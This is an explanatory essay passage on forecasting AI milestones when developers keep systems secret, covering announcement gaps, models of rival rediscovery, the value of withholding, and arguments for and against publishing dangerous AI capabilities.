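These rules are sensible, since nobody can settle a question on evidence they can't see. But anyone who reads the answers as the dates when the systems will first exist will expect them too late, by the length of the gap. In October 2025 the median forecasts were October 2027 for the weaker system and June 2033 for the stronger one. By July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed August 2028 and October 2032.

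Forecasts of the interval between two events can also be wrong if one event is kept secret longer than the other. On another Metaculus question, about how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will arrive, the median forecast in October 2025 was 32.8 months. Suppose forecasters date both events by their announcements, and weak AGI is announced three months after it is achieved and superintelligence nine months after. An interval of 32.8 months between the announcements would then mean a true interval of about 27 months.

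The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses an even later event. Its expert panel estimated when most panellists will agree that AGI exists. The median estimate was 2050, assuming this happens before 2100. A secret system could hardly produce that agreement until most panellists had heard of it and been persuaded.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone that could happen in private: the arrival of an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project still has to estimate the date largely from public evidence. The *Timelines Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario by members of the project, included a step to account for "the internal-public gap". The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added test results for Gemini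 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, all released models.

In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the AI companies. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling of (uplift − 1) every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. In the simplest version of the method, the wait is

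5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months

The length of the wait depends heavily on the present uplift, which outsiders can't observe. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. A study by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found an uplift as low as 1.04, which would lengthen the wait to 44 months.

The forecasters suspect that company staff overestimate their uplift. They also took the growth rate partly from staff surveys, but a steady bias would distort it less than the starting level. Reported uplift at Anthropic rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so (uplift − 1) doubled about every two months. Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend, so the forecasters dated it to when the trend would have reached its level, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. This adjustment corrects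 for an unusually large jump in capability, but not for the weeks when only insiders had the model.

### Does a rival already have it?

When a developer announces a dangerous capability, forecasters also need to estimate whether a rival already has it. The following illustrative model uses rates chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Suppose a leader reaches the capability first and announces it three months later. Each of four rivals reaches it at a rate of 0.1 a month, which means about a 9.5% chance in any one month. Their combined rate is 0.4 a month, so the chance that at least one rival already has the capability when the leader announces it is 1 − e^(−0.4 × 3), or about 70%.

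Now suppose nobody knows how hard the capability is to reach. Either all rivals have a rate of 0.2, or they all have a rate of zero because they lack something the leader has. If the two cases are equally likely, each rival's mean rate is still 0.1, but the chance that at least one has the capability falls to 0.5 × (1 − e^(−2.4)) = 45%.

Most of this fall comes from the rivals sharing the same uncertain rate. If each rival's rate were independently 0.2 or zero, with equal probability, the result would be 64%, because one rival being stuck would not make the other three more likely to be stuck. The table also gives the results for ten rivals.

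| Each rival's monthly rate | Chance with 4 rivals | Chance with 10 rivals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70% | 95% |
| 0.2 or zero, separately for each rival | 64% | 92% |
| 0.2 for all or zero for all | 45% | 50% |

When rivals share the same uncertainty, the chance of rediscovery can't exceed 50% however many rivals there are, because half the time they all fail. A forecaster who multiplies the number of well-funded companies by an average rate will then be overconfident.

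AI companies are more likely to succeed or fail together because they read the same papers, buy similar chips and train on much of the same text. DeepSeek's method for training reasoning models, for example, could not have worked for any company until it had a good enough model to start from.

Shared uncertainty also makes the first rediscovery very informative. If one rival finds the capability, the rate cannot be zero for all of them, and another of the remaining three should find it 1.7 months later on average. With a known rate of 0.1, the average would be 3.3 months. If rivals always announced immediately and none had done so after three months, the chance that the rate is zero for all of them would rise from 50% to 92%. But if they also wait three months before announcing, their silence during those months is no evidence of whether they can find the capability.

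### How much delay does withholding buy?

The same model can estimate what the leader gains by keeping the capability secret. If publication would give it to the rivals at once, secrecy delays them until the first one finds it independently. With a known rate of 0.1 per month for each rival, their combined rate is 0.4, so the average delay is 1/0.4, or 2.5 months. With the shared uncertainty, the average delay is 1.25 months if the rivals can find the capability, and if they can't, they never rediscover it.

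A single average describes that second case badly. Over two years, counting "never" as 24 months, the average delay is 12.6 months, about five times as long as with known rates. Nearly all of that delay comes from the half of cases in which the rivals are stuck. The leader's bet therefore usually gains either a few weeks or the whole two years.

The model overstates the benefit of secrecy when publication leaves rivals with work to do. After OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, DeepMind took about seven months to train a better model. If reading a paper only doubled each rival's rate from 0.1 to 0.2, the first rival would arrive after 1.25 months with the paper and 2.5 without it, so secrecy would gain 1.25 months. Announcing the capability but keeping the method secret could also raise rivals' rates, and would then gain less time than complete silence.

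### "Someone will find it anyway"

People who favour publication often argue that secrecy is pointless because someone will find the capability anyway. That conclusion follows only if someone will find it, will do so soon, and will misuse it, and if any delay before then has no value.

When many people are looking for the same thing, there is good evidence for assuming that someone will find it. Christiano doubts that general tricks such as step-by-step prompting depend much on one person having the idea. The assumption is a poor guess for obscure flaws. Outsiders made public only about a third of BUSBY's secret flaws in 14 years.

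Whether something will happen "soon" depends on what people need the time for. A delay of 2.5 months is long enough to repair many software flaws and distribute the update, but probably not to change how banks check a customer's identity. A ten-week delay can help a great deal if a repair takes eight weeks, but it hardly helps if the repair takes three years.

People most often skip the premise about misuse. All four rivals in the model could be companies with no wish to attack anyone, in which case their discovery does no direct harm. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, discuss this problem in the debate over GPT-2. One worry was that governments would use such models for propaganda, though some could perhaps build a similar model themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that we should consider everyone who might misuse the research, not just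 the most capable. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it, a range of skill they call the "Goldilocks zone".

Shevlane and Dafoe also object to justifying publication by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons this way, the prediction comes true, even if they would all prefer that nobody published. They want researchers to ask instead which decision they would want the whole field to make. This is a good rule for setting norms, but forecasters can't use it because they have to estimate what other groups will probably do.

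### When well-meaning rivals publish

A rival that means no harm may still make a dangerous capability public because it misjudges the consequences. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why this becomes more likely as more parties are able to act. Each party acts only if it expects the result to be good overall, but its estimate may be wrong. If any one of them can act alone, a single overly optimistic estimate can lead to release, and a larger group is more likely to include one.

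For example, suppose publication would do harm of size 1, and each party's error in estimating that harm follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each party then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging publication to be beneficial. The chance that at least one publishes is about 50% with four parties and 58% with five (the leader and four rivals). Each rediscovery adds another party that might publish, even if all of them mean well.

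Bostrom and colleagues mention that in the late 1970s, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. Several governments had each kept the secret, but the staff thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether publishing was a mistake.

Their remedy is a principle of conformity, under which each party becomes less willing to act alone. In one version, each party requires a larger expected benefit when more parties could act. If true values and errors both average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, a party acts only if it estimates a benefit of at least 0.54 when there are two parties, or at least 1 when there are four. To follow this rule, a party has to know or estimate how many others could act, which secrecy hides. In the model with known rates, about one rival on average has the capability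 when the leader announces, which would make two parties.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle. This is a serious objection to a general rule against acting alone. The curse does harm only when the action is bad on balance, and much of the information released against others' wishes may have been worth releasing. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* disputes the common belief that the curse applies to all agents. Bostrom and colleagues agree that sufficiently rational agents can avoid it without communicating. It seems optimistic to expect this of companies that compete for customers, since the model leaves out self-interest.

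### When publication helps defenders

Whether earlier publication does more good than harm depends on whether defenders or attackers can make better use of the information. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that software flaws are an unusually favourable case for publication. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers can install it automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so publishing it after a patch is ready often helps defenders more.

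Other weaknesses are much harder to repair. In 2003 a security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system. Criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out benefits such as faster science, so a publication could increase misuse and still be worthwhile overall.

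Capabilities like those of Mythos Preview fall between these cases, because a patch removes one flaw but not the ability to find others. Publishing a repaired flaw therefore spreads much less capability than publishing the model's weights. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar distinction: publishing a new insight helps highly skilled groups most, publishing code helps less skilled ones, and publishing weights helps those who can't afford to train a model.

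The premise that someone will make a discovery anyway can also weaken the case for publishing it, because defenders gain less from reading about the discovery if they would soon have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and may be more likely than attackers to make the discovery.

### Should developers reveal what their systems can do?

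A developer can reveal what a system can do without explaining how to build it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011), which examines the risks of spreading true information, explains why even such an announcement can be dangerous. A general idea may be enough for a well-prepared developer to work out the details. Drawing attention to information that is already public can also help an adversary choose among many ways to do harm. But clumsy attempts to suppress information can have the same effect, because they suggest that it is valuable.

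Bostrom is cautious about policy and does not try to estimate how common these harms are. He also writes that if a country can't keep its military research secret for more than about one generation of weapons, developing weapons faster won't lengthen its lead and will only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. If AI companies face a similar limit, the leading company could gain more safety by slowing down than by guarding its discoveries more closely.

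Christiano argues for sharing information about AI capabilities, including detailed test results. Developers who underestimate their systems are likely to take too few precautions, and he expects governments to respond mainly to clear evidence of dangerous abilities. He thinks the companies working hardest to advance AI already understand their models well, so test results would mostly inform other people. His "wild guess" is that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI development.

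Part of his reasoning is that faster progress now can mean slower progress later, because companies use up the easy improvements earlier. He guesses that speeding up progress on AI agents built from language models by one day would delay later progress by half a day. He also thinks a day of research on AI risks is about twice as valuable once systems are very powerful. The half day gained later would then be worth as much as the day lost now, which helps explain why he worries less than others about acceleration.

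The ratio of 5 to 10 depends on guesses, and Christiano writes that his argument is neither complete nor fully convincing. He was also defending publishing work by a group he had helped to start. DeepSeek's response to o1 suggests that announcements affect leading developers more than he assumed. His argument supports publishing a warning that a model can do something dangerous more strongly than it supports publishing details of how its developers achieved it.

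As a compromise, Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their best internal results on a leaderboard once they pass agreed scores on certain benchmarks, while keeping the weights secure. He accepts that this would help some bad actors, but thinks the benefits are worth it. It would also improve forecasts, because outsiders would no longer have to guess how far ahead the best hidden system was, at least for the abilities the benchmarks covered.

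### Adjusting a forecast

Without such a leaderboard, a forecaster can allow for hidden systems as follows:

1. Decide which of the four dates the question asks for, and check its resolution rules.
2. In the data behind the forecast, replace announcement dates with the earliest known dates of existence. Where only some models have such dates, keep the two kinds separate, since mixing them can create a false trend.
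3. Choose several possible gaps between existence and publication, with a probability for each. Give long gaps more weight than they have in the known cases, which mostly come from models that developers eventually disclosed.
4. For each gap, find the chance that the capability will be public by the target date plus that gap. The weighted average of these chances is the probability that it will exist by the target date.
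5. To estimate whether a rival has it, do the calculation once on the assumption that it is easy for everyone and once on the assumption that it is hard for everyone, then weight the two results.
6. To estimate when it will be widely available, add the measured open-weight lag to the public date, but leave some probability that nobody will match it within the period.
7. Revise the forecast when a rival announces the capability, and count silence as evidence only after rivals have had time to announce.

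As an example of the fourth step, suppose a forecast gives a 30% chance that a capability will be public by the end of 2027. The forecaster puts a 25% probability on a gap of one month, 50% on five months and 25% on twelve. If the chances that the capability will be public by those later dates are 32%, 40% and 52%, the chance that it will exist by the end of 2027 is

0.25 × 32% + 0.5 × 40% + 0.25 × 52% = 41%

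This assumes that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when the capability becomes public. If the forecaster expects more secrecy in later years, the later dates need longer gaps.

The sixth step needs particular care when a jump is unusually large. In August 2026, a general lag of about four months would have implied that a Chinese model was already as capable as Mythos Preview, but the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* judged this to be probably false.

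Some forecasts don't need the fourth step. The AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder already refers to a system inside the leading company, so subtracting a release gap would count that gap twice.
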